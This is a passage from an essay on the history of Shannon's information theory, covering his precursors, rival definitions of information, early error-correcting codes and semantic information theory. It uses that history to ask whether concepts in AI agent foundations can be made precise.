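In the same comments, another participant doubts that many of the field's central problems are ready for mathematicians of either kind. MIRI tried in the early 2010s to divide the subject into self-contained mathematical problems, and later mostly gave up on solving its technical agenda in time. One unsolved problem concerns counterlogicals, suppositions that contradict logic or mathematics, such as "if 7 were not prime". A program that reasons about its own choices may need them, because it has to consider what would happen if it gave an output that, mathematically, it does not give. Nothing in mathematics corresponds to such a supposition, so the commenter thinks that even listing the properties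 a theory of counterlogicals should have will require progress in philosophy.

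## The case that Shannon's problem was ready to be solved

By 1948 engineers had run electric telegraphs for about a century and telephone networks for about seventy years. Some historians conclude that this experience had made the problem ready to be solved, and that somebody would have solved it around then even without Shannon. If so, his work is a poor model for agent foundations, which has no comparable record of working systems. The historical evidence supports this view for only parts of the theory, so the measure of information, the formula for a noisy telephone or radio channel, and the coding theorems should be judged separately.

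### Measuring information before Shannon

Telegraph engineers used the statistics of English from the start. In 1837 Alfred Vail, Samuel Morse's assistant, visited a print shop and checked the type cases to see which letters printers used most. Morse code gives the common letters the shortest signals. By about 1920, according to Lundheim's *On Shannon and "Shannon's formula"*, telegraphy was so mature that new equipment brought only small gains, and it was natural to ask how close engineers were to a limit.

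Harry Nyquist, an engineer at the telephone company AT&T, took up the question in *Certain Factors Affecting Telegraph Speed* (1924). He gave the speed at which a line carries what he called "intelligence" as

W = K log m

Here m is the number of current values the sender can choose from, and K depends on how many current values the line can carry per second. A line with four current values is twice as fast as a line with two, because each pulse carries as much as two pulses on the two-value line. Doubling the speed again takes sixteen values. According to Nautilus' *How Information Got Re-Invented* (2017), Nyquist recommended that telegraph networks use more current values and then turned to other work, since his job was to produce practical results.

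Ralph Hartley wanted a single scale for telegraphy, radio and television. In *Transmission of Information* (1928), he considered a sender who makes n selections from s symbols, and who can therefore send sⁿ different sequences. He didn't use sⁿ itself as the measure, because it grows explosively with n, while a telegraph system finds one ten-word message no harder to send than the one before it. He wanted information to grow in proportion to n. He also wanted two systems that can send equally many sequences to carry equal amounts of information. Only a logarithm does both:

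H = n log s

If a telegraph has three current values (negative, zero and positive) and the operator makes ten selections, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sequences. Hartley's measure H is then 10 × log₂ 3 = 15.8 bits, so sixteen on-off pulses could replace the ten three-valued pulses. Hartley also left the meaning of the symbols out of the measure, as Shannon later did.

Hartley's formula doesn't take probabilities into account. It gives 2 bits per letter for the four-letter source A, B, C, D, which has an entropy of 1.75 bits. The source that emits 1 with probability 0.11 has an entropy of 0.5 bits per symbol, but the formula gives 1 bit, so an engineer who relied on it would build a line twice as fast as necessary.

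By 1948 Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, had also included probabilities in the measure of information. *New identities for the Shannon-Wiener entropy function with applications* (Bruen, 2021) cites the mathematician Alfréd Rényi's statement that Shannon and Wiener reached the entropy formula independently that year. Ludwig Boltzmann had used essentially the same expression decades earlier in the physics of gases. Wiener thought that the statistician R. A. Fisher had also had the idea of a theory of information at about the same time. Without Shannon, engineers could still have found the measure in Wiener's *Cybernetics*, but little guidance on how to use it.

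### How noise entered the problem

Shannon said in 1984 that Hartley's paper had inspired him but had left out noise, the best encoding and probability. Lundheim asks why it took another twenty years to account for noise, when this only required replacing the number of levels in Hartley's formula with a number that depends on the signal-to-noise ratio.

Part of his answer is that noise had only recently begun to matter. On early long lines, a weak signal disappeared. Vacuum-tube amplifiers, which became practical around 1910, could boost it, but they also amplified the noise. After Harold Black patented the feedback amplifier in 1927, engineers could chain several stages and amplify signals hundreds or thousands of times, and noise became one of the main limits on a system. By the 1930s, they routinely spoke of the signal-to-noise ratio. The researchers of the 1920s had known about noise,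 but they considered it one of the imperfections to ignore when looking for fundamental limits.

Two inventions of the 1930s showed that engineers could reduce noise by using more bandwidth, the range of frequencies that a signal occupies. In 1922 John Carson had argued that frequency modulation (FM), which varies the frequency of a radio wave instead of its strength, would use more bandwidth without reducing noise. Edwin Armstrong kept experimenting and showed that FM could greatly reduce noise if the bandwidth was wide enough.

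Alec Reeves introduced pulse-code modulation in 1937. The sender measures the voltage of a telephone signal thousands of times a second, rounds each measurement to one of, say, 256 levels, and sends the level as eight on-off pulses. Equipment along the line only has to detect whether each pulse is on or off and send a fresh one, so noise doesn't build up with distance. A ninth pulse would take an eighth more bandwidth and halve the rounding error. Lundheim considers this invention a major reason so many people found the capacity formula at about the same time. Shannon began the 1948 paper by writing that methods such as pulse-code modulation, which exchange bandwidth for signal-to-noise ratio, had "intensified the interest" in a general theory.

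Lundheim also considers whether the engineers of the 1920s lacked the mathematics they needed. Wiener had only just begun to publish on random processes, and few engineers could have used his results. But of the people who reached the capacity formula in the 1940s, only Shannon and Wiener argued from probability theory. The others used mathematics that any engineer of the 1920s knew.

### The war and Bell Labs

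Shannon started on the problem before the war. In February 1939 he wrote to Vannevar Bush, his mentor at MIT, that he had been working "off and on" on the general properties of telephone, radio, television and telegraph systems (quoted in Rioul 2018, *This is IT*).

His war work was closely related. Fire control, the aiming of anti-aircraft guns, requires predicting where an aircraft will be from noisy measurements of where it has been. In a classified report that Shannon read, Wiener treated prediction from noisy data as a statistical problem, and Shannon later wrote that communication theory owed much of its basic philosophy to Wiener. Shannon also worked on ciphers, and in a classified 1945 memorandum on cryptography he used the quantity he later named entropy, but called it "uncertainty". Nautilus traces both lines of work to his interest in the statistics of messages, which help a codebreaker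 for the same reason they help an engineer compress messages.

Bell Labs' contribution is harder to judge. It employed Hartley, published his work and Nyquist's in its own journal, and put Shannon among people who were developing pulse-code modulation. But Nautilus describes the theory as a private project that Shannon worked on for about eight years, mostly in the evenings in a small Greenwich Village flat. He resented the time his assigned work took from it. He discussed it with very few colleagues, among them Barney Oliver, and never worked closely with Hartley, who was near retirement. When John Pierce told him he should write up one idea or another, Shannon is supposed to have asked what "should" meant. Bell Labs gave him the problem and colleagues who could use the answer, but it doesn't seem to have asked him for a theory.

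### Other people with the same formula

The result that communication engineers knew best gives the capacity of a channel of bandwidth W, in hertz, when the signal arrives with average power P and the noise has average power N:

C = W log₂(1 + P/N) bits per second

The capacity of a channel with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise comes from the mutual information H(Y) − H(Y|X), worked out for voltages instead of digits. If the signal has power P and the noise has power N, the uncertainty about one measurement of the output, given the input, is ½ log₂(2πeN). The output has power P + N, and its own uncertainty is greatest when it is Gaussian too, at ½ log₂(2πe(P + N)). Subtracting the first uncertainty from the second leaves ½ log₂(1 + P/N) bits per measurement. A signal of bandwidth W allows 2W independent measurements a second, so the capacity is W log₂(1 + P/N) bits a second. A telephone line with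 a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times as powerful as the noise can carry about 29,900 bits a second.

Rioul and Magossi (2014), in *On Shannon's Formula and Hartley's Rule*, name Wiener and five others who published or defended formulas similar to Shannon's in 1948. Jacques Laplume, a French engineer, came first, in April. C. W. Earp's paper appeared in June, with a footnote dating the original version to October 1946. William Tuller, at MIT, had just finished the basic work when he heard of Shannon's in the spring of 1946, and he learned no details until the summer of 1948. André Clavier spoke at the same New York meeting as Shannon in late 1947. In *Evaluation of transmission efficiency according to Hartley's expression of information content* (1948), he used his formula to compare existing pulse systems with an ideal one. Stanford Goldman derived the formula again but had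 first learned of it from Tuller, so there were slightly fewer independent discoveries than names.

All of them except Wiener counted levels. Tuller assumed that a receiver can't recognise a change in voltage smaller than the noise, but immediately recognises one as large as the noise. If S and N are now the typical voltages of signal and noise, the receiver can distinguish 1 + S/N levels, and Hartley's measure gives 2W log₂(1 + S/N) bits a second. Engineers usually call this Hartley's rule. Rioul and Magossi prefer to name it after Tuller, because Hartley's paper contains no such term for noise.

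Lundheim writes that most readers would consider Tuller's formula equivalent to Shannon's. Since power goes with the square of voltage, S/N is the square root of the power ratio, which makes it easy to compare the two on the 3,000-hertz line:

| Signal power divided by noise power | Shannon's formula (bits per second) | Tuller's formula (bits per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29,900 | 30,200 |
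| 10 | 10,400 | 12,300 |
| 1 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| 0.01 | 43 | 825 |

The difference hardly matters on a clean line, but on a very noisy one Tuller's figure is 19 times too high, and no code can come close to it.

Counting levels does give the exact capacity for a different kind of noise, as Rioul and Magossi show. Suppose the sender uses voltages of −3, −1, 1 and 3, and the noise adds anything between −1 and 1 with equal probability. The levels are far enough apart that the receiver never confuses them, so each pulse carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits without an error-correcting code. The average signal power is (9 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5 and the noise power is 1/3, so Shannon's formula also gives ½ log₂(1 + 15) = 2 bits. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so it can turn any level into any other, and the engineers who counted levels had no argument that messages could get through reliably at the rates they calculated.

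Hartley asked which symbols a receiver can distinguish "with certainty". On a line that flips 11% of its binary digits, the receiver can never be certain whether a 0 or a 1 was sent, so a strict count gives one distinguishable symbol and a rate of zero. An engineer who ignores the noise counts two symbols and gets a rate of 1 bit per digit. The capacity is actually 0.5 bits per digit, which no method of counting symbols can give.

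Wiener came closer than anyone else. He worked with probabilities, computed what he called the excess of information about X when we know Y, which is the mutual information, and got exactly ½ log₂(1 + P/N). But Rioul points out that Wiener never stated a precise communication problem, so nothing in his work shows that a sender could use the quantity he had calculated. Lundheim calls error-free transmission the most astonishing part of Shannon's work and writes that Wiener had not even hinted at it. Without Shannon, the formula would still have appeared in 1948, but not the knowledge that some code achieves it.

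### How close anyone was to the theorems

Even Lundheim, who argues that the formula's time had come, considers Shannon's general theory clearly ahead of its time. Robert McEliece, in a textbook that Rioul and Magossi quote, held that the times were ripe for Einstein's special relativity but not for information theory.

In *examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* (2024), John Wentworth asked for discoveries that nobody else was close to making, and put Shannon's theory first on his own list. The nearest earlier work he knew of was Nyquist's, which was twenty years older and had none of the core ideas about the fungibility of capacity. In another online debate he compared the theory with the transistor, which also came from Bell Labs. The transistor's inventors worried that a university laboratory would invent it first, but Wentworth found no sign of a similar race to prove the coding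 theorems. He thought few people even saw a problem to solve, because they assumed that different signals needed different hardware.

A reader of Wentworth's list suggested that the field may have been "ripe and ready" anyway, since rivals a short way behind Shannon would never have had the chance to publish. The reader wanted testimony from Shannon's peers that none of them had been close, but warned that peers may just be gracious. Some such testimony comes from Robert Fano, who later worked with Shannon. According to Nautilus, he called the promise of reliable transmission below capacity "unknown, unthinkable".

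One of Wentworth's critics in the online debate argued that the need for Shannon's theory was new. Telegraph clerks had always corrected errors from context, and a clerk who read SLRINGTIME could guess SPRINGTIME. Encryption removes the context, so one wrong letter can ruin a message. The critic said that Shannon's war work had made him one of the first hundred people to face this problem, and that somebody else would soon have solved it. Wentworth replied that many thousands of people had worked on cryptography before Shannon.

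The need probably arose earlier than the critic claims. Merchants had long saved on telegraph charges by using code words that each stood for a whole phrase, and a clerk who received a garbled code word had very little to help him guess the original. Noisy lines were also an old problem. When the first transatlantic cable began to fail in 1858, after less than a month of service, its operators could only ask each other to slow down and repeat.

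The simplest theorem didn't require new mathematics either. The proof that random codewords work on the 11% channel needs only counting and the law of large numbers, which dates from 1713. Shannon needed the newer theory of random processes for sources like English, but a telegraph engineer in 1900 could have followed the argument for a line that flips digits independently. Nobody produced that argument at the time, which suggests that nobody had asked the question.

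Other critics accepted that the theory was original but doubted that it had sped up any practical device by even five years. Wentworth answered with the example of error-correcting codes. He thought their designers would have known what to aim for if they had known the limit, much as James Watt learned from Joseph Black's theory of latent heat where a steam engine wasted its heat. A critic replied that anybody could send four digits twice, with a check digit on each copy. That takes ten digits and survives any single error, while Hamming's code takes seven, and a saving of 30% soon stops mattering when the cost of electronics halves every few years. The critic added that codes are only practical with digital computers, which had just arrived. Wentworth thought that clerks or simple machines could have done the coding on a busy nineteenth-century cable.

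### Error-correcting codes up to 1950

Wentworth said he would change his mind if shown that somebody had found a reasonably efficient error-correcting code before Shannon, or at the same time, without knowing information theory. Neither side in the debate mentioned commercial telegraph codes, which nearly meet that description.

The Saturday Evening Post (1948) described a Brazilian castor-bean grower who wired the code word NFHIU, meaning "cannot sell", to a merchant in New York. It arrived as NHFIU, which meant that the merchant should sell if he could not do better. He sold, and the grower lost a lot of money. The magazine blamed most such errors on code books in which words differed by only one letter.

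Compilers had a remedy by 1932, when the American cryptologists William Friedman and Charles Mendelsohn published a mathematical note on code words. The compilers made sure that any two words in a code book differed in at least two letters. One way to do this is to number the letters from 0 to 25, choose four of them freely, and pick the fifth so that the sum is divisible by 26. If one letter changes, the sum is no longer divisible by 26, and the clerk knows that the word is damaged. This rule allows 26⁴ = 456,976 of the 26⁵ = 11,881,376 possible five-letter words. No rule that keeps the two-letter difference can allow more, because two words with the same first four letters can differ only in the fifth.

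The sum rule would not have caught the castor beans error, because swapping two letters changes the word in two places but leaves the sum the same. Friedman and Mendelsohn gave a table for building words so that no swap of neighbouring letters produces another valid word. Swaps of letters with one letter between them were almost as common as swaps of neighbours. Compilers who tried to exclude both kinds came close to 90% success, and could do better only by giving up large numbers of words.

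These codes detect errors but can't correct them. Under the sum rule, a word with one wrong letter could have come from any of five valid words, one for each position, so the clerk has to choose by context or ask for a repeat.

Hendrik van Duuren, a Dutch telegraph engineer, automated the request for a repeat in the 1940s, for teleprinters that worked over radio. Each character in his code consists of seven pulses, exactly three of which are on, so there are 35 possible characters. A receiver that counts any other number of on pulses signals for a repeat. The scheme catches any single error but misses a pair of errors that turns one pulse on and another off. On the 11% channel, 44% of characters would arrive intact, 47% would trigger a repeat, and 8% would print as the wrong character. Van Duuren designed the code for much better radio links, where it worked well.

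The idea of correcting errors without repeating the operation came from computing. Hamming (1950), in *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes*, says he started from large computing machines, which must perform a huge number of operations without a single error in the final result. Telephone exchanges already used self-checking circuits to keep wrong numbers rare. His seven-digit code, which Shannon had already printed in 1948, lets a machine correct a single error and carry on. Its construction doesn't depend on entropy or capacity, which supports the critics. But Hamming worked at Bell Labs and, by Wentworth's account, shared an office with Shannon, so we can't tell from his code what people would have invented without Shannon.

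Marcel Golay, who worked for the US Army Signal Corps, started from the example in Shannon's paper and published a short note in 1949 with stronger codes. One of them uses blocks of 23 digits, 12 of which carry the message, and corrects up to three errors per block. Noise can flip at most three of 23 digits in 1 + 23 + 253 + 1,771 = 2,048 ways, and the 11 check digits distinguish exactly 2¹¹ = 2,048 cases, so each case corresponds to one error pattern and none is left over. The code still fails on about 24% of blocks on the 11% channel, and its rate, 12/23 = 0.52, is slightly above that channel's capacity.

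| Code | Date | Message share | What the receiver can do | Independent of Shannon? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telegraph words differing in two letters | By 1932 | 4 letters in 5 | Detect any one wrong letter | Yes |
| Van Duuren's teleprinter code | 1940s | 5.1 bits in 7 pulses | Detect any one wrong pulse and ask for a repeat | Yes |
| Hamming's seven-digit code | Printed 1948 | 4 digits in 7 | Correct any one wrong digit | Unclear, since Hamming was a colleague |
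| Golay's 23-digit code | 1949 | 12 digits in 23 | Correct any three wrong digits | No |

Error detection did not need information theory. Engineers would very likely have learned to correct single errors without it within a few years, because computers needed it and Hamming's method is simple. Wentworth's test therefore counts partly against his view, though no efficient error-correcting code from outside Shannon's circle appeared before 1948.

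None of these codes would have led an engineer to expect the noisy-channel theorem. Hamming's method also produces blocks of 15 digits with 11 for the message, and blocks of 31 with 26. On a channel that flips 1% of its digits, the 7-digit blocks fail 0.2% of the time, the 15-digit blocks 1% and the 31-digit blocks 3.8%. An engineer would naturally conclude that a faster code must be less reliable. Yet all three codes send message digits at rates well below the channel's capacity of 0.919, so other codes exist that are just as fast and make errors as rare as one likes. Designers who kept improving their codes might eventually have asked how good a code could be, but there is no known evidence that anyone besides Shannon had asked by 1948.

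## The case that Shannon succeeded by leaving meaning out

Asking how good a code can be requires first deciding what the code is for. Shannon chose reproducing symbols, a much narrower purpose than informing people. On one view, he succeeded because this choice replaced the everyday concept of information with a different one under the same name, rather than clarifying it. If that is right, researchers who want to make agency precise should look for a part of it they can leave out.

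### What the telephone company could ignore

Shannon conceded at the start of his 1948 paper that messages often have meaning, but added: "These semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem." Warren Weaver, who explained the theory to general readers in 1949, warned them not to confuse information with meaning. He wrote in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver’s Introduction* that a message full of meaning and pure nonsense can carry equal amounts of information. Nonsense can even carry more information than meaningful text. A letter picked at random from the alphabet carries 4.7 bits, while a letter of English text carries about half as much, by Shannon's 1948 estimate of the redundancy of English.

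That result would be strange in a theory of what people learn from each other, but it didn't harm a telephone company, which sells delivery. Its subscribers do the understanding themselves, and if the words arrive as the speaker sent them, so does any meaning they had. IBM Research's *What happens when information theory accounts for reasoning?* makes the same point about the internet, which moves the bits of a medical diagnosis and of a cat picture in the same way.

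Shannon also kept the effects of meaning on the statistics of messages. English speakers write TH more often than XP because of the words they want to use, and an encoder can use that difference in frequency to shorten messages without identifying any of the words.

An engineer would need to know what a message means if some errors were bound to get through, because those errors should fall on the unimportant words. The castor-bean grower lost his money to a garbled telegram, but a misspelt greeting would have done him little harm. Below the channel's capacity, however, the coding theorem lets the sender make errors as rare as one likes, so nobody has to choose which words to protect. Shannon stated the irrelevance of meaning as a starting point, but it was partly something he proved. It doesn't hold everywhere, because some signals, such as speech on a telephone call, only have to be reproduced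 approximately, and deciding which distortions are acceptable requires knowing something about the listener.

### Fisher, Gabor and Donald MacKay

Other scientists had already given "information" exact definitions that were closer to the everyday idea of learning about something. The oldest was the statistician Ronald Fisher's. In a 1953 lecture, the Dutch mathematician van Dantzig still named Fisher's 1925 work as one of the two sources of the theory of information.

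Fisher's information measures how precisely data can fix an unknown quantity. Suppose an engineer doesn't know how often a line flips its digits and wants to estimate the rate p by watching some of them. Each digit then supplies 1/(p(1 − p)) units of Fisher's information about p. Comparing that with Shannon's measure of the same errors gives an odd result:

| True share of digits that flip | Shannon's entropy of the errors, per digit | Fisher's information about the rate, per digit | Typical error of the estimate after 1,000 digits |
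|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 0.500 bits | 10.2 | 1.0 percentage point |
| 50% | 1.000 bits | 4.0 | 1.6 percentage points |

The two measures rank the lines in opposite orders, and both are correct because they quantify different things. Shannon's gives the number of digits needed to report which errors occurred, and Fisher's gives how well the engineer can estimate the error rate from those errors.

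The physicist Dennis Gabor published a theory of communication in 1946. A signal can't be confined to both an instant and a single frequency, so it always covers some area on a plot of time against frequency. The smallest possible area is one half (a frequency range of one hertz for half a second, say). Gabor called this unit of information a "logon", and each logon carries one number. A telephone line with a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz can therefore carry 6,000 numbers a second. This count is correct, but it ignores noise. If the signal goes from a thousand times as powerful as the noise to only equal to it, the line's capacity by Shannon's measure falls from 29,900 bits a second to 3,000, but Gabor's count stays at 6,000.

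The most ambitious rival was Donald MacKay of King's College London, who wanted a theory of what scientists learn by measuring things. Anta (2023), in *Information, meaning and physics*, describes the scheme MacKay presented at a symposium in London in 1950, which combined Gabor's structural information, Fisher's metric information and Shannon's selective information. For a night of temperature readings, the structural part would be the number of independent readings, the metric part their precision, and the selective part how surprising they were. MacKay thought such a theory also had an exact place for meaning, since an observer's measurements are always about something.

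Gabor, MacKay and their colleague Colin Cherry became known as the English school. In Britain they used "information theory" for this study of scientific method and called Shannon's work "communication theory". According to Anta, Americans began to call Shannon's theory "information theory" after the London symposium, and the English school gradually lost the name. In 1953 Robert Fano wrote to Cherry that the term covered four fields nobody could combine: Shannon's, Gabor's, Fisher's and "miscellaneous speculations". Even Gabor grew wary of how vaguely MacKay used the word. MacKay's theory did not appear as a book until 1969.

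Physicists continued to work on the school's question after the school had ended. In 1951 Jerome Rothstein described measurement as communication, with the thing measured as the source and the instrument as the transmitter. Léon Brillouin began a 1956 book by separating information from knowledge, which he said had no numerical measure. Anta argues that by the later chapters Brillouin was using "information" for what an observer knows about the molecules of a gas, and attributes his choice of Shannon's vocabulary to its prestige. Physics was one of several sciences that borrowed the theory in these years.

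So the outcome of this rivalry is only weak evidence for leaving meaning out. It was partly due to fashion, and Shannon's measure didn't displace Fisher's in estimation, the task Fisher's was suited to. In the 1940s Harald Cramér and C. R. Rao proved that an unbiased estimate can't have a variance below one divided by the total Fisher information. On the 11% line, estimating the error rate by the share of flipped digits attains that limit exactly. Fisher's information thus has a limit and a method that attains it, as Shannon's does, but for estimation. MacKay's concept was broader than either, but he had no comparable theorem.

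### Measuring what a sentence says

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap and the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel restored meaning more carefully. Their paper *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information* (1952) measures the information in a sentence by the possibilities it excludes. Its example is a census of a village with three inhabitants, a, b and c, which records only whether each is male or female and young or old. Each inhabitant can be any of four kinds, so the village has 4³ = 64 possible states.

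They define two measures. The first, cont, is the probability of the states that the sentence rules out. The second, inf, is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability of the states that remain. If all 64 states are equally likely, some sentences score as follows:

| Sentence | States ruled out | cont | inf (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a is female or a is not female | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a is male or b is young | 16 | 0.25 | 0.415 |
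| a is female | 32 | 0.50 | 1 |
| a is a young man and b is a young woman | 60 | 0.94 | 4 |
| A full description of all three | 63 | 0.98 | 6 |
| a is female and a is not female | 64 | 1 | infinite |

The last row has troubled philosophers ever since. A contradiction is true in no state, so it rules out all 64. Its probability is zero, which makes its information, log₂(1/0), infinite. Adjusting the formulas wouldn't help much, because the result follows from a requirement that looks harmless, that a sentence's information includes the information of any sentence it implies. In standard logic a contradiction implies every sentence, so it must contain the information of all of them. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted this. They wrote that a contradiction is "too informative to be true" and that they were not measuring truth.

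The philosopher Luciano Floridi's remedy is to count only true sentences as information and to measure how informative they are by how closely they fit the actual situation, so contradictions score nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) illustrates an awkward consequence with a caterer. If exactly 200 guests will come, "201 guests" is false and "between 100 and 200 guests" is true, but the caterer would much rather hear the false one. Floridi therefore has to separate being information from being informative.

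Carnap and Bar-Hillel needed two measures because their intuitions about amounts of information conflicted. One intuition is that learning that someone is male and then that they are young should add the same amount of information each time. This holds for inf, which gives 1 bit for each fact, but with cont the second fact adds only half as much as the first. Another intuition is that two facts together shouldn't carry more information than the sum of what each carries alone. This fails for inf. If two clues each narrow 64 possibilities down to 32 but have only one possibility in common, each carries 1 bit alone and together they carry 6. Carnap and Bar-Hillel concluded that people have at least two concepts of amount of information. The conflict disappears for averages such as Shannon's entropy, because the expected inf of two answers together is never more than the sum of their separate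 expected values.

Their theory has a deeper difficulty with its probabilities. If all 64 states have equal weight, nobody can learn from experience. A visitor who has met two young men should still give the third inhabitant an even chance of being male. Carnap and Bar-Hillel considered that unacceptable as a general method. Another weighting, developed by Carnap, raises the chance to 2/3, so "c is male" carries 0.585 bits instead of 1. Both weightings are logically consistent, and no count made in a village of three would settle which to use, whereas an engineer can estimate how common the letter E is by counting letters in a book.

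Where such probabilities are available, the semantic theory gives sensible answers. Carnap and Bar-Hillel imagine somebody who thinks that Jones is bright with probability 1/4, average with 1/2 and dull with 1/4, and who gives Jones an intelligence test. Finding out Jones's intelligence directly would give 1.5 bits of information on average, but the test, with the error rates they assume, gives only 0.25 bits, and they call it "a pretty poor one". Their calculation is the same as Shannon's for mutual information, with Jones's intelligence as the input and the test score as the output. Including meaning had not made the mathematics harder, but they had no task like the telephone company's, for which somebody could prove that 0.25 was the best or worst that anyone could do.

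### Communication between people who can reason

Carnap and Bar-Hillel described an ideal receiver who immediately draws every logical consequence of a message. To this receiver, "17 × 19 = 323" carries no information. Seven decades later, in *New fundamental limits incorporating logical reasoning into Shannon’s information theory*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), IBM researchers Lastras, Lenchner and colleagues (2026) ask how many bits a sender needs when the receiver can make logical deductions.

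In their model, Alice knows a sentence S, and Bob knows a weaker sentence R that follows from S. Bob needs to prove a third sentence Q, which also follows from S. Alice doesn't have to send Q or S, only enough for Bob to deduce Q using R. As in the census, each sentence corresponds to the set of possible states in which it is true.

Suppose there are 1,000 possible states and Bob starts out knowing nothing about which is the true one. Alice knows it is one of a particular 110. Bob needs to prove a sentence Q that is true in 890 states, including Alice's 110. Alice needs about 500 bits to describe her 110 states exactly, because marking 11% of a list takes 0.500 bits per entry, the entropy of a source that emits 1 with probability 0.11. Describing the 890 states takes the same number of bits. But Bob can prove Q from any set that includes Alice's 110 states and leaves out the 110 where Q is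 false, regardless of which of the other 780 it includes.

Alice can use this freedom if she and Bob agree beforehand on a list of random sets. Each set includes each state with probability one half, so it treats all 220 important states correctly with probability 2⁻²²⁰. Alice can expect to find a suitable set among roughly the first 2²²⁰, and writing down its position in the list takes about 220 binary digits, less than half as many as either exact description needs.

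The general result has the same form. Let s, q and r be the average shares of states in which S, Q and R are true. The lowest possible cost, in bits per state, is Λ(s, r − q), where

Λ(a, b) = a log₂((a + b)/a) + b log₂((a + b)/b)

In the example, s = 0.11, q = 0.89 and r = 1, so the communication required is Λ(0.11, 0.11) = 0.22. If Bob needs everything Alice knows, q equals s and the formula gives 0.500 again. Lastras and colleagues prove that codes can come close to the amount the formula gives when there are many states and, under extra assumptions, that no code can do better. Shannon's theorem also has both parts.

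The random set that Alice picks contains about half of the 780 free states, so Bob ends up ruling out about 500 states when he only needed to rule out 110, and teaching him less would take more communication. When Bob is to learn everything Alice knows, the limit stays the same even if Alice doesn't know what he already knows, provided they can exchange messages. A rougher model suggests that correcting a false belief can take far more communication than filling a gap, and that the ratio grows without bound as the belief becomes more specific.

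The theory is still far from practical use. It requires a finite number of possible states, and that number doubles with each additional yes-or-no fact. The experiments used ten such facts, or 1,024 states; 300 would give more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. The proof that no code can do better assumes that the sentences are true or false at random, independently for each state, which is unlike how people acquire knowledge. Practical codes reach the limit only in special cases, such as the example with two groups of 110. In the tests, these codes used several times fewer bits than ordinary compression programs, but those programs had to reproduce a whole sentence, which is harder.

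Even so, the result rules out the strongest version of the view, on which a theory of information can have no theorems of Shannon's kind unless it ignores meaning. Lastras and colleagues put back one part of meaning, what follows from what, and got a limit and codes that approach it. They could do this because they had given Bob a definite task, and they left out everything else about meaning, such as why Bob cares about Q. Shannon's theory, which ignored meaning, also came long before theirs. *Breaking through the classical Shannon entropy limit* (2025), an earlier paper on the same approach, credits Shannon's theory with a massive impact on communication and computing during years when others kept proposing to bring meaning back.

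### Clarifying a concept or changing the subject

Carnap used the term "explication" for replacing a vague concept with an exact one that serves the same useful purposes. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) he gave four criteria for a good replacement. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to take its place in most uses, though large differences are allowed. It should have exact rules. It should be fruitful, meaning that people can use it to state many general laws or theorems. And it should be as simple as the other three criteria permit. One of his examples was "fish". The everyday word once covered whales, and zoologists replaced it with a concept that excludes them, because far more general statements are true of all the animals that remain.

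By these criteria Shannon's entropy is exact and simple, and it is hard to think of a more fruitful definition. It only partly matches the everyday concept of information. As in ordinary usage, a message that was certain to come carries no information, a rare message carries more than a common one, and the information in independent messages adds up. But entropy leaves out whether a message is true and what it is about. Carnap and Bar-Hillel's inf is about as exact and simple, and it is closer to the everyday concept because it at least applies to the content of a sentence. The two differ almost entirely in fruitfulness, which is also where Shannon himself looked to justify his definitions.

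The philosopher P. F. Strawson objected to this procedure in 1963. He argued that giving a scientific substitute for an everyday concept to someone puzzled by that concept is as useless as giving a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that they wish they understood the human heart. Carnap replied in the same volume that everyday language is like a pocketknife, useful for many purposes, but that some jobs need a special tool, such as the microtome that cuts slices of tissue for a microscope.

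Both descriptions fit the history of information. Shannon's definition served engineers very well, but it did not help people who wanted to know what it is to learn something from a message. Shannon seems to have agreed with Strawson about this limit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote in 1950 that no single concept of information was likely to serve every use. Lastras and colleagues quote his 1953 remark that entropy "can hardly be said to represent the actual information". The exact definition also did little to stop Brillouin, a capable physicist, from confusing information with knowledge. If deconfusion means that people stop talking nonsense about a topic, Shannon achieved it for the transmission of messages but not for information in general. That limited success fits Shimi's requirement that one always deconfuses a concept for some application.

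Leaving meaning out was not enough to produce the theory. Hartley left it out in 1928 and Gabor in 1946, and neither found a coding theorem. The omission helped Shannon because a clear task remained, and because he could prove what was possible in that task.

### Six conditions

Communication met six conditions that another concept may not meet. These conditions come from a single success, and they can't all be necessary, because Turing defined computation without using probabilities and before anyone had built a general-purpose computer. But if a concept fails several of them, Shannon's example gives little reason for confidence that it can be made precise.

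1. **An agreed task.** Everybody in the business wanted the same thing, to reproduce at one place a message selected at another. Anyone could check whether a system had succeeded by comparing what went in with what came out.

2. **A part of the concept that can be dropped.** Subscribers supplied the meaning themselves. A system that reproduced their words preserved the meaning without representing it, so a theory without meaning still covered the whole of the company's problem.

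3. **Probabilities that can be estimated.** Printed tables of how often letters, pairs of letters and words occur in English already existed, and Shannon used them. Engineers could also send a known signal down a line and count the errors.

4. **A limit on all designs.** No code, including those nobody has thought of, can send messages reliably at a rate above the channel's capacity. On the line that flips 11% of its digits, that is 0.5 bits per use.

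5. **Designs that approach the limit.** Random codes come as close to capacity as one likes if the blocks are long enough.

6. **Working systems to test on.** Telegraph, telephone, radio and pulse-code modulation were all in use or under development by 1948. Engineers could calculate the capacity of an actual line and measure how much it carried.

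## How quickly and how widely the theory paid off

Communication met all six conditions by 1948, but some of the most capable early readers of Shannon's theory missed its main result, and engineers needed 45 years to find practical codes that came close to the limit. This contradicts Altair's belief that the theory succeeded as soon as people read it and that every reader was immediately deconfused.

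### The first readers

Shannon's Bell Labs colleague John Pierce wrote in *The Early Days of Information Theory* (1973) that the theory came as "something of a delayed-action bomb". He considered most papers on information theory up to 1950 irrelevant to Shannon's work, including much of the London symposium where Donald MacKay presented his rival theory. Pierce was a friend of Shannon's and was writing with hindsight, but two early reviews support his view.

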